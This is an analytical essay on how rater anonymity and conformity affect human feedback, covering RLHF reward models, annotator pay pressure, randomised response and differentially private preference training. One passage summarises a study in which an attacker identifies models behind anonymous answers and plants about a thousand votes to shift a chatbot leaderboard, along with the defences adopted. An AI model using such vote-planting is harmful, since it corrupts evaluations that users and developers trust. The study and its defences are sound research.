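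Secrecy helped least where the main danger was the rater's own bias or lack of interest. Skating judges kept favouring their compatriots, and anonymous students answered carelessly. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on retaliation, which includes randomised experiments and hundreds of thousands of real transactions. It comes from students with little at stake and a skating reform that changed several things at once.

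Many raters face both dangers. *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) works out how an organisation might balance them. In its model, each expert judges one aspect of a proposal, such as the research, teaching or service of a candidate for promotion, and cares only about that aspect. The candidate succeeds only if all the experts vote yes, and will blame anyone known to have voted no.

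Suppose the quality of each aspect is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, and rejecting the candidate is worth 0. If each of n experts votes yes with probability φ, by accepting anything above a certain standard, the organisation's expected gain is

w = φⁿ(1 − φ).

Three experts who fear no blame each vote yes when the aspect they judge is above 0, so φ is one half and the gain is 0.063. They reject too many good candidates for a weakness in one area. The gain is highest, at 0.105, when φ is three quarters, meaning each expert accepts anything above −0.5. Some fear of blame would push them towards this threshold. But if they are so afraid that they always vote yes, φ is 1 and the gain is zero, because the committee accepts every candidate.

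Name-Correa and Yildirim conclude that the organisation should publish the votes when experts worry too little about blame and keep them secret when they worry too much. In between, it should publish only the number of votes on each side. Pressure from the candidate helps in this model only because it opposes the experts' existing bias. The candidate wants promotion whether or not it is deserved, and the experts would otherwise be too strict. If a small share of the votes is enough for acceptance, the committee already accepts too much and secrecy is always better. Similarly, making raters answer to an audience does not correct their bias if they already lean towards the answer the audience wants.

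### Hidden from peers, visible to an auditor

An organisation can hide ratings from colleagues and the person rated but still let an auditor see who gave them. eBay's star ratings come close to this arrangement.

In the small model, a rater with no internalised norm and a private view of 2 reports 4.0 when certain of being identified. Suppose that colleagues account for 0.7 of the audience's weight of 1, and the auditor for 0.3. If only the auditor can see the mark, k falls from 1 to 0.3 and the report falls to 2.9, which removes more than half of the distortion. The rest remains because the rater assumes that the auditor also approves of answer B.

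An auditor who judged the rater's care, and not the verdict, would in principle remove the remaining pressure to conform. For example, the auditor could show a rater the same pair of answers twice, weeks apart and in reverse order, and check whether the choices agree. Only inconsistency would count against the rater. A 1999 review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock supports this approach. They found that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they do not know the audience's views and the audience cares about how they reached a judgement, not which one they reached.

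Favouritism is harder to detect because a biased rater can be consistent. An auditor would have to look for patterns across many ratings, such as a skating judge who keeps marking compatriots higher than the rest of the panel does. The auditor needs a record of who gave each mark, but the record need not be public. The auditor must also have no stake in the result, so the national skating federations were not suitable.

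Comparing raters with one another can itself create pressure to conform. If an auditor treats any frequent disagreement with the majority as a sign of poor work, raters can protect themselves by guessing what most of the others will choose, even when their colleagues cannot see their marks. The comparison is a fair test when the auditor is looking for a particular bias, such as a judge favouring one country, because the auditor can check whether the differences follow nationality.

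## Anonymity in the rating of AI behaviour

AI companies collect ratings of their systems from paid annotators, ordinary users and recruited members of the public, and websites rank chatbots by the votes of unnamed visitors. These groups differ in who can see their ratings and in how an unwelcome rating could harm the rater. But companies and websites usually turn the ratings into scores with a similar short formula, which one can use to work out how much damage a given amount of conformity can do.

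### From comparisons to a reward model

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide it into three stages. A company first trains a language model on selected prompts paired with good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Finally, the company trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour after the first stage.

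The scores predict choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted share of raters who choose B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(B) − r(A)]).

Only the gap between the scores matters, and a gap of zero predicts an even split. If a share p of raters actually choose B, the gap that fits their choices is

r(B) − r(A) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

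Suppose 45 per cent of raters privately prefer the cautious medical answer B. If every rater marks honestly, the reward model scores B 0.20 below A. If 20 per cent of raters mark B whatever they think and the rest answer honestly, B's share of the marks rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45, or 56 per cent, and B scores 0.24 above A, even though most raters prefer A. Only 11 per cent of the marks are false, because 45 per cent of the conformers would have chosen B anyway.

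The last stage of training can magnify the error. Suppose the chatbot gives A and B equally often before this stage. In the standard version of the method, the odds of B against A afterwards are e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for change. If β is 1, the chatbot gives B exactly as often as raters chose it. If the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.1, even a small gap makes the chatbot give one answer much more often than the other.

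| | No conformers | 10% conformers | 20% conformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of marks for B (%) | 45.0 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| Fitted gap | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.24 |
| How often the trained chatbot gives B, if β = 0.1 (%) | 12 | 55 | 92 |

If anonymity cut the share of raters who conform from 20 to 10 per cent, it would remove half the false marks and a little under half of the effect on the chatbot, but B would still win narrowly. Because private opinion is nearly even here, the majority changes if about 9 per cent of raters conform. If only 30 per cent privately preferred B, about 29 per cent would have to conform.

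Hiring more raters makes the wrong result more certain, because it reduces random variation but not the effect of conformity. Chance typically moves B's share by about five percentage points with 100 raters and by half a point with 10,000, but the conformers add 11 points in both cases. A panel of 101 would produce a majority for B about 89 per cent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 would almost always do so.

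Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same argument about stress. They suspect that it changes what annotators reward, but present this as an untested hypothesis. They also point out that checks on agreement between raters will not reveal a shift that all the raters share, because the raters will still agree with one another.

A shift shared by raters can also affect how the reward model scores answers that nobody rated. If raters tend to score medical, legal and financial answers higher when they include warnings, the reward model may learn to reward warnings in general.

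### Paid annotators

People who rate chatbot answers through a crowdwork platform often work alone under an account number. Their ratings are usually hidden from other annotators, but the client can match each rating to an account and may refuse to pay for work it considers poor.

When a client rejects a worker's task, the worker can lose future jobs as well as the payment. For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of AI outputs. Workers needed more than 10,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97 per cent. For another part of the study, in which six workers ranked 13 outputs at a time, the minimum approval rate was 99 per cent. At that threshold, a worker needs 99 approved tasks to offset a single rejection.

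The researchers asked the workers who compared pairs to follow their own preferences, and hid the models' names. They paid the six workers who ranked outputs a bonus of at least $5 a round, based on the quality of their work. When there is no right answer, a worker paid this way has good reason to wonder which preferences the client will consider high-quality. Other clients set their own rules, so this study does not show how strict a typical client is.

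When a client has no fact to check a preference against, it may check how often each rater agrees with the others. In the worked example, a rater who prefers A and marks it will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 44 per cent of the time. Marking B raises this to 56 per cent. If several raters notice this and switch, B becomes even safer for the rest. Replacing names with account numbers would not help, because the client could still measure agreement for each account.

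In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that annotators are usually chosen partly for how little they disagree with other raters. They argue that data workers in insecure jobs put pleasing the client ahead of giving their honest opinion to avoid losing money, a behaviour they call "performative alignment". They say the threat of non-payment leads workers in poorer countries to suppress what they know from their own cultures and guess what the client wants.

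This review is the most direct description of preference falsification among the people who label data for AI. It is an interpretation of other people's research, though, and its passage on non-payment relies on a few studies from 2022. Only 35 of the 346 papers reviewed focused on the Global South, where Munir and colleagues think the pressure is strongest. The review covers labelling of all kinds, so it does not estimate how many comparisons of chatbot answers would change if workers felt safe.

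Compliance is appropriate when a company hires annotators to apply its guidelines. A rater who privately likes blunt advice but rates the cautious answer higher, as the guidelines require, has done the job properly. The rating becomes misleading when the company, or someone who later uses the dataset, treats it as evidence of what people prefer. Anonymity could make the data worse for a company that wanted its guidelines applied, because it could no longer find and correct the annotators who ignored them.

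### Users, website visitors and citizen panels

People who rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are often logged in, so the company can link the rating to the account and the conversation. Other users cannot see the rating, and the company has no obvious reason to punish a customer for disliking an answer.

Users may worry more about exposing the conversation itself. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, includes one from a user who expected a company to link all their uploads to their Gmail account and wondered whether a private browser window would at least limit the tracking. This is a single comment about uploads, not ratings. But someone with similar worries may not want to draw attention to a conversation about their health or marriage by rating it. They would probably leave such conversations unrated, like the Berkeley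 students who abstained when their votes were public, and the ratings would then come mostly from people with less to hide.

On public comparison sites, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors' names do not appear beside their votes, and visitors have no pay or work to lose. Hiding the models' names also matters, because visitors might otherwise take a famous model's reputation as evidence of quality.

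When voters are anonymous, one person can vote many times. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested an attack on an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind. They could tell which model had written an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, so hiding the models' names did not stop an attacker from voting for a favourite. About a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings.

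These sites also use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a planted vote has the same effect as a conformer's mark. If honest visitors prefer model A by 55 to 45, one planted vote for B for every ten honest votes produces a tie. Planted votes are then 9 per cent of all votes, the same share as in the reward model example. An attacker needs the fewest planted votes to reach that share when a model is new and has few votes.

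Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences such as limits on the rate of voting, checks for automated visitors, and logins. These all help the operator tell visitors apart. A site can keep voters' names from the public and from the companies whose models it ranks, but it cannot easily stop repeat voting if it knows nothing about who is voting.

Researchers also recruit panels of citizens to say how AI should behave. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reproduces the consent form from one such study. Participants chose between two possible AI behaviours in ten scenarios, and answered each scenario twice. They came from Prolific, a platform that finds paid participants for research. According to the form, the researchers collect an "anonymized Prolific participant ID" and each person's age range, gender, education, comfort with technology,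 health situation and political orientation. They keep the data for seven years and may publish it.

This is closer to confidentiality than anonymity, since the platform can presumably match the ID to an account, and the background details might help others identify someone. But the participants have little to fear. The form promises payment at the advertised rate and describes the study as about preferences, so they have no obvious reason to guess what the researchers want. Some may repeat their first answers to look consistent.

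Other panels discuss a question before they vote. Munir and colleagues favour discussion among raters because it brings out reasons and local knowledge that a rating alone would omit. Discussion also reveals members' views to one another, so hiding the final votes would protect only those who had kept quiet or changed their minds.

### Ratings without a firm opinion behind them

All this assumes that a rater has a private preference to hide. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters have none. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Raters may similarly produce a rating because the task requires one, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

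Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent each annotator was in two datasets of people's ratings of AI. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors should mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent annotators must have leaned in a particular direction.

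*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators' recorded preferences were swapped and the annotators did not detect the change. Reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible problem on the usual performance measures. A promise of secrecy is unlikely to bring out a firmer opinion from someone who does not notice that the record shows the opposite of what they chose.

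Testing for consistency does not detect conformity, because a rater who always marks the cautious answer is consistent. Removing inconsistent raters can increase the conformers' influence. Suppose a group of 100 raters contains 20 conformers who always mark B, 60 honest raters of whom 45 per cent prefer B, and 20 who answer at random. B gets 57 per cent of the marks. Removing the 20 random raters raises its share to 59 per cent.

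Task design can also influence ratings, whether or not anyone is watching. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concerns ways to lead people, through interface design and other measures, to give feedback that fits the researchers' chosen mathematical model. This may make the feedback easier to learn from, but it also means that an anonymous rating still reflects the questions and screens shown to the rater.

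### When an evaluator can see the use of AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether others could see raters' judgments of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on people using AI advice, which is a different task from rating AI.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers with data annotation experience on Upwork in July 2025. They sorted images into categories, saw an AI's recommendation after each choice, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would evaluate them, and 30 per cent would receive a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

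Workers switched in 30.5 per cent of cases when the specialist could not see it and in 26.2 per cent when the specialist could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent when they were visible. The workers had reason to expect to be penalised for using AI. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate others, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended on picking accurate colleagues.

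Almog also tried to reassure some workers by telling them that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but these workers used the AI no more than the other workers whose choices were visible.

The workers hid their reliance on AI even though the specialist saw anonymised profiles. They could still lose the second job over a bad evaluation. This suggests that removing paid annotators' names will achieve little if the evaluation of their work can still affect their next contract.

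The second experiment removed the career consequences. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people on Prolific a similar task and paid a bonus if their answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone then joined a one- to two-minute video call to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also compare their use of AI with the average. This group used the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

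Participants showed their faces but used their Prolific numbers as screen names. They held back even though the stranger on the call did not know who they were. The effect may be stronger among people in general, because people who disliked video calls could decline to take part. Almog also expects people to care more about the opinion of colleagues they will meet again.

These results show that annotators and similar online workers respond to being seen, even when doing so leaves them worse off, but they do not show how visibility would affect a comparison of two chatbot answers. The Upwork participants seem to have worried that following the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and marking the cautious answer as better would not give that impression. If visibility moved marks towards B as much as it moved choices on Upwork, B would rise from 45 to about 49 per cent,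 just short of a majority.

The findings apply more directly to annotators who check labels proposed by an AI. Munir and colleagues report that this arrangement is becoming more common, and that people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion instead of doing the work needed to disagree. If an evaluator could see how often annotators accepted the AI's labels, the annotators might disagree more. Disagreeing more lowered accuracy in Almog's experiments, but it could improve the labels where the AI is often wrong.

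### Choosing for an AI that will learn

Raters may also change their choices because they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People who were told that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than people who were not. The first group still did so in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train an AI.

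An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes the procedure in detail. Participants responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from other people, offering them between $1 and $6. They received 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer would cost them at most 15 cents. Larger stakes might weaken the effect.

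Participants may have rejected unfair offers for strategic reasons. In the first experiment, they expected a second session against the AI they had trained, with a bonus three times as large, so teaching it to be fair could earn them more. But in the second experiment, some participants knew that only other people would face the AI, and they rejected unfair offers as often as those who were training it for themselves. They may still have hoped that others would do the same for them. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested strategy more directly by having some participants train an AI to respond to their own future proposals. These participants would have earned more from an AI that accepted unfair offers, but they still rejected such offers, which makes profit an unlikely motive.

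Participants who were training an AI may also have conformed because they felt watched. In every round they saw a picture of a webcam, which reminded them that the AI would learn from their choices. Fear of an audience can strongly affect this kind of decision. In a Chinese experiment reported in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, people could accept or reject an offer of two yuan out of ten. When neither the proposer nor the experimenter would know their choice, 31.3 per cent rejected it. When at least one of them would know, between 52.6 and 59.2 per cent did.

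Conformity could explain why the habit lasted into the later session, since the researchers could still see every choice. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) provides stronger evidence against conformity. Most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices but did not read how it would do so, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. A vague sense of being watched should have affected participants whether or not they had read the explanation. However, in the first of the study's two experiments, participants chose whether to read it, and those who did may already have been more conscientious.

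The third possible explanation is that participants sincerely wanted the AI to treat people fairly. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool cautioned that participants may not have felt a strong duty to make AI more ethical. The experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

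Some kind of conviction, considered or instinctive, fits the results best, but nobody has ruled out that the audience also contributed. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same explanation of the training, leaving out the webcam, and making only half of the choices truly anonymous. If people still rejected more unfair offers when nobody could trace their choices, the audience could not be the main cause.

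Treiman and colleagues regard the change as a problem for AI systems that are supposed to learn unbiased preferences, and it is one if a company wants to predict which offers people will accept in ordinary life. But a person can reasonably accept a bad deal and still want an AI to learn that such deals are unfair. If a company wants to know how its AI ought to behave, the choices people make when they know about the training may be better evidence, because they may reflect what people think is fair.

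### What anonymity would remove

The four sources of conformity vary in strength across the four settings. The strengths in the table are judgements based on how each setting works, since nobody has measured them side by side.

| Setting | Fear of an audience | Other people's judgement | Norms followed in private | Perceived identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Strong, because of pay and future work | Strong, through guidelines and feedback | Can grow over months of work | High |
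| Logged-in users | Weak, mostly about the conversation | Weak | Everyday standards | High if they think about it |
| Visitors to comparison sites | Very weak | Weak while models are unnamed | Everyday standards | Low |
| Citizen panels | Weak in a survey, stronger in a meeting | Weak in a survey, strong in a meeting | A sense of civic duty | Moderate |

Paid annotators have the most to gain from anonymity, provided it stops their marks from affecting their pay. It would not change what they have learned from the guidelines or the habits they have formed. Suppose half of the conformers in the worked example fear for their income and the other half mark B out of a sense of duty. Full anonymity would free only the first half to mark what they prefer, and B would keep a narrow lead with 50.5 per cent. Whether that lead is an error depends on whether the second half would still endorse the guidelines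 after thinking about them.

Anonymity would probably do more to increase the number of user ratings than to change the ratings users already give. It would also not correct a well-known bias in such data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match their own views. People who rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with them are usually sincere, so they would give the same rating anonymously.

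Visitors to comparison sites already have most of the protection that anonymity can offer, so more of it would mainly make it easier to vote twice. Members of a citizen panel who answer a survey alone have little need to hide their answers from each other. If the panel meets, an anonymous ballot would protect a member who silently disagreed, but it would not undo the effect of hearing everyone else argue for the other side.

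## Ways to make a rater's secrecy credible

A company can make its promise of anonymity to paid annotators more believable by collecting ratings in a way that leaves it with little information about who gave which rating.

### Letting chance hide the answer

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed using chance to hide respondents' true answers even from the interviewer. In one version, the respondent spins a pointer out of the interviewer's sight. It lands on "true" with probability p and on "false" otherwise, and the respondent answers truthfully or falsely, as the pointer indicates. The interviewer hears the answer but does not know where the pointer landed. Warner expected people to cooperate more readily because each answer reveals less.

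Suppose raters use this method to choose between answers A and B, and a share π of them privately prefer B. Marks for B come from raters who prefer B and answer truthfully, and from raters who prefer A and give the opposite answer. The share of marks for B is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

The company knows p and can count λ, so it can estimate π:

π̂ = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1).

If p is 0.75 and 30 per cent of raters prefer B, 40 per cent of the marks will be for B. The company then calculates (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, which gives the original 0.30.

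Randomised response makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 2p − 1 also magnifies random variation. With 1,000 raters, an ordinary question has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or 0.014, if everyone answers truthfully. With randomised response it is √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000)/0.5, or 0.031, so the company would need about 4.6 times as many raters to be equally precise. At p = 0.5 the answers contain no information, and at p = 1 the method becomes an ordinary question.

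Randomised response can be worth using. In the earlier medical example, 45 per cent of raters preferred the cautious answer B, but conformers raised its share of the marks to 56 per cent. If all the raters followed the pointer under randomised response, the estimate would return to 45 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 3 points for 1,000 raters.

But the correction also magnifies the effect of raters who ignore the pointer. If 10 per cent of raters always mark B, the estimate is 55.5 per cent, almost as wrong as when 20 per cent conformed under the ordinary question. In this example, randomised response improves the result only if it persuades about half of the conformers to follow the pointer.

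### Many ratings from one person

Computer scientists describe this kind of protection as differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. It is "local" if the randomising happens before the data reach the collector. The parameter ε measures the protection, and smaller values are stronger. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), a rater's true choice survives with probability

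p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

A p of 0.75 therefore corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single protected choice can change an observer's odds by at most a factor of e^ε, which here is 3. A supervisor who thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that a rater prefers B would raise that estimate to 71 per cent after seeing a mark for B, but the rater could still plausibly deny preferring B.

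A company that trains a reward model on randomised marks has to correct for the randomisation. In the example, 47.5 per cent of the marks would be for B, so an uncorrected model would score B 0.10 below A instead of 0.20. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a correction factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) during training, which is the same as 1/(2p − 1) and equals 2 here.

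The protection weakens quickly when one person rates many items. Over 100 pairs, a rater who always prefers the cautious answer will have about 75 marks for it, and a rater who never does will have about 25, so a supervisor could easily tell them apart. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so 100 ratings at ln 3 give a total of about 110.

To keep the total at ln 3, each rating could have only a hundredth of it, so the true choice would be recorded with a probability of 50.3 per cent. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) worked out the effect on a reward model in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. By their formula, if the same number of raters each give 100 ratings instead of one, the bound on the error becomes about nine times as large. If each person's whole record didn't need to be protected, the extra ratings would reduce the bound.

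Randomising also makes it harder to check whether raters are careful. If an auditor shows raters the same pair twice, with p at 0.75 and a fresh spin each time, a perfectly consistent rater's two marks will match only 62.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for someone who clicks at random. The auditor would need roughly 60 repeated pairs to tell them apart with any confidence, and every repetition would further reduce the rater's privacy.

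### Do people trust the method?

Randomised response works only if people understand it, trust it and follow its instructions. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined 38 studies. In six of them, researchers already knew that the participants had done or experienced what they were asked about. On average, 38 per cent of answers in these six studies were wrong under randomised response, compared with 42 per cent in face-to-face interviews, 46 per cent by telephone, 47 per cent on written questionnaires and 62 per cent on a computer.

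The differences are uncertain because only one study tested each of the last three methods, and randomised response did worse than a face-to-face interview in two of the six studies. In the other 32 studies, researchers did not know the true answers, so they took more admissions to mean more honest answers. By that standard randomised response usually did better, especially on the most sensitive topics, but its success varied widely and the meta-analysis could not explain why. Only one study used Warner's original design. Most used variants in which randomly selected people must say "yes" whatever the truth, or answer a harmless question instead.

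Some other evidence is encouraging. Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth* describes a study of people who had voted on a "personhood" bill. Sixty-five per cent of the sample had voted no, but only 40 per cent admitted it when asked directly. The article presents a coin-flipping version of randomised response as a good solution. In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim turned Warner's method into a laboratory game and found that people told the truth significantly more often with randomisation than without it.

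A large test with online workers was less favourable. For *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which also supplies raters for AI research, and analysed the answers of 6,152. Participants could win $2 by correctly predicting the roll of a die or by rolling a six, and they reported for themselves whether they had won. The survey then asked whether they had been honest, either directly or through one of three forms of randomised response.

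Two of the three forms did nothing to reduce misreporting. The third, the "crosswise model", asks people whether their answers to two questions are the same or different. One question is sensitive and the other might concern a parent's birthday. More cheaters admitted cheating under this method, but so did more people who had not cheated. Counting only admissions would have made it look like the best method by far. None of the three was more accurate overall than asking directly. Participants were told that their answers would not affect their payment or approval, so they may have had less to fear than a rater whose client evaluates every mark.

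John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, offer an explanation for such failures. In nine experiments, they found that people worry that others will read an innocent answer as an admission. Someone who has done nothing wrong may refuse to say "yes" when a coin flip requires it. This can make estimates lower than those from direct questions, and even negative. With p at 0.75, for example, at least a quarter of answers should be "yes", and the formula gives a negative share if fewer are. The problem disappeared when the researchers presented the behaviour as desirable, and it shrank when they made a simple change designed to reduce the worry.

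A rater who sincerely prefers the cautious answer faces the same worry when the pointer indicates that they should mark the blunt one. If they refuse, they add to the marks for the cautious answer, and the correction doubles the resulting error.

If software randomly reversed some marks after raters had chosen, nobody could disobey the pointer, but raters would again have to trust a promise from the company, this time about its software. They can check a die or coin for themselves. Unless an outsider whom the raters trust inspects the software, a company has to choose between a method that raters can verify and one that they cannot disobey.

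### Private training and its cost

Jiang and colleagues measured how much accuracy language models lose when training protects the privacy of people's choices. They trained three small models on a public dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the better of two replies. The table shows how often the models favoured people's preferred reply on examples held back from training. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

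| Protection | Pythia-2.8B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 59.0 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 61.1 |

At ε = 1, randomised response reverses about 27 per cent of the choices and lowers accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points. PrivDPO, the researchers' own method, lowers it by 1.2 to 2.7 points. It adds randomness to each training step instead of to the choices, so that the errors cancel out on average. The researchers ran most versions only once, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

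PrivDPO is more accurate than randomised response, but it does less for a rater who fears the company. It protects raters' choices from someone who examines the finished model, but the company sees the true choices during training. Randomised response, which reverses some choices at random, can also protect raters from the company if the reversal happens before the company receives the choices. Reversing them earlier should not affect accuracy, because the reversed choices look the same wherever the reversal takes place.

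These guarantees also cover only one choice at a time. Zhang and colleagues tried to protect all of a person's ratings together, using 50 ratings from each of 1,800 people in a post-summarising task. At ε = 3, no private method produced a model whose summaries beat the starting model's even half the time. At ε = 8, their own method raised its win rate on one model from 39 to 63 per cent. But an ε of 8 allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000, which would not reassure a rater who understood it.

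Privacy can seem to do no harm to a model's performance when the setting is so weak that it hardly changes the data. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, applied randomised response to answers from opinion surveys. On one set of questions, they scored how closely a model's answers matched the spread of human answers. The score was 0.686 before training, 0.843 after training without privacy, and 0.748 with ε = 1. At the weaker setting of ε = 5, the loss almost vanished. In another experiment, with four possible answers and 1,500 training examples, they calculated that ε = 9 would be expected to change less than one label, so the model loses nothing at that setting.

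A user's prompt may also be as revealing as the rating. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes a way to protect both, which learns general patterns of preference from the private data and uses them to label new answers to public prompts. At ε = 2, a model trained on this artificial data achieved a win rate of 56 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for one trained on the real data. This does not show that privacy improves training, because another language model wrote the artificial answers and they may have been better. The company also has to hold the real data before it can produce the artificial data.

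### Changing who sees what

A company can do a good deal without any randomising, by changing how it pays raters and handles their marks.

| Measure | Source of conformity it reaches | Quality control it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Fear of an audience, if raters trust the method | Most checks on individual raters |
| Separating pay records from ratings | Fear for pay and future work, and perceived identifiability | Tracing careless or biased raters later |
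| Ending pay for agreement with the majority | Fear for pay | A cheap test for random answers |
| Hiding other people's ratings | Reliance on their judgement | Raters' chance to learn from one another |
| Pooling ratings before release | Fear of clients, the public and later identification | Outside checks on individual raters |
| Making ratings unprovable | Threats and bribes | Raters' means of proving that a record is wrong |

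These measures don't affect norms that raters have internalised. A rater who chooses the cautious answer out of conviction or habit will still give it as the true answer, both when the pointer lands on "true" and when using an untraceable account.

A company could pay raters without linking them to their ratings by giving each qualified rater a supply of single-use digital tokens. The rating system would accept one token for each task and issue a receipt, which the rater would take to the payroll office. With the right cryptography, the company can check that a token is valid without knowing who received it. The tokens also stop anyone from rating the same item hundreds of times. But the time of a rating can identify a rater if, for example, only one person was working late on a Sunday, so the company should delete exact times or record only the week.

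Quality checks then have to come before the system removes the link between the ratings and the rater's account. For example, the system could mix in questions with a known answer, such as which of two replies gives the correct dose of a drug, and reject a batch with too many mistakes. The company could not later look for a rater who always favoured one model. An outside auditor could keep the link for that purpose, but the ratings would then be confidential rather than anonymous.

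As with Almog's freelancers, removing names achieves little if the company still evaluates each rater's choices, for example by paying for agreement with the majority. The company may lose little by ending such payments, because agreement is a poor test of care on disputed questions. In the medical example, an honest rater who marks A agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who clicks at random, so the test penalises honest dissent more than carelessness. It works much better on questions with an obvious answer. If 95 per cent of raters choose the same option, a rater who chooses it agrees with a colleague 95 per cent of the time, while the random clicker still agrees only half the time. A company could therefore keep the test for easy questions and drop it for disputed ones.

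An incentive for truthful answers could also make raters more honest. In *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about dubious research methods. Adding such an incentive increased admissions, so anonymity alone had evidently not produced complete honesty. The increase was largest for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend.

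One incentive of this kind rewards answers that are more common than people predict. Suppose raters expect 70 per cent of marks to be for B, but only 45 per cent are. A then gets 55 per cent instead of the expected 30, so raters who marked A earn a bonus. This removes the advantage of guessing the majority's choice. But if nearly everyone marks B and correctly expects others to do so, A is no more common than predicted, and a rater who honestly marks A earns no bonus. The theory also relies on assumptions that real groups of raters are unlikely to meet in full.

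Guidelines and training still influence raters who cannot see each other's ratings until everyone has finished, and a rater who misunderstands a medical term will not discover the mistake from colleagues' marks. A company can keep some of the benefit of discussion by collecting ratings before raters talk and again afterwards. If it hides individual marks in both rounds, raters can change their minds without anyone noticing.

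### What a published total reveals

A published total can reveal how people voted even if nobody can link a vote to a name. Suppose a panel of five votes on which answer is better, and the company reports that all five chose B. Everyone now knows how each member voted. If the result is four to one, an outsider can't tell who dissented, but each member of the majority knows it was one of the other four. If the majority tell each other how they voted, they can identify the dissenter.

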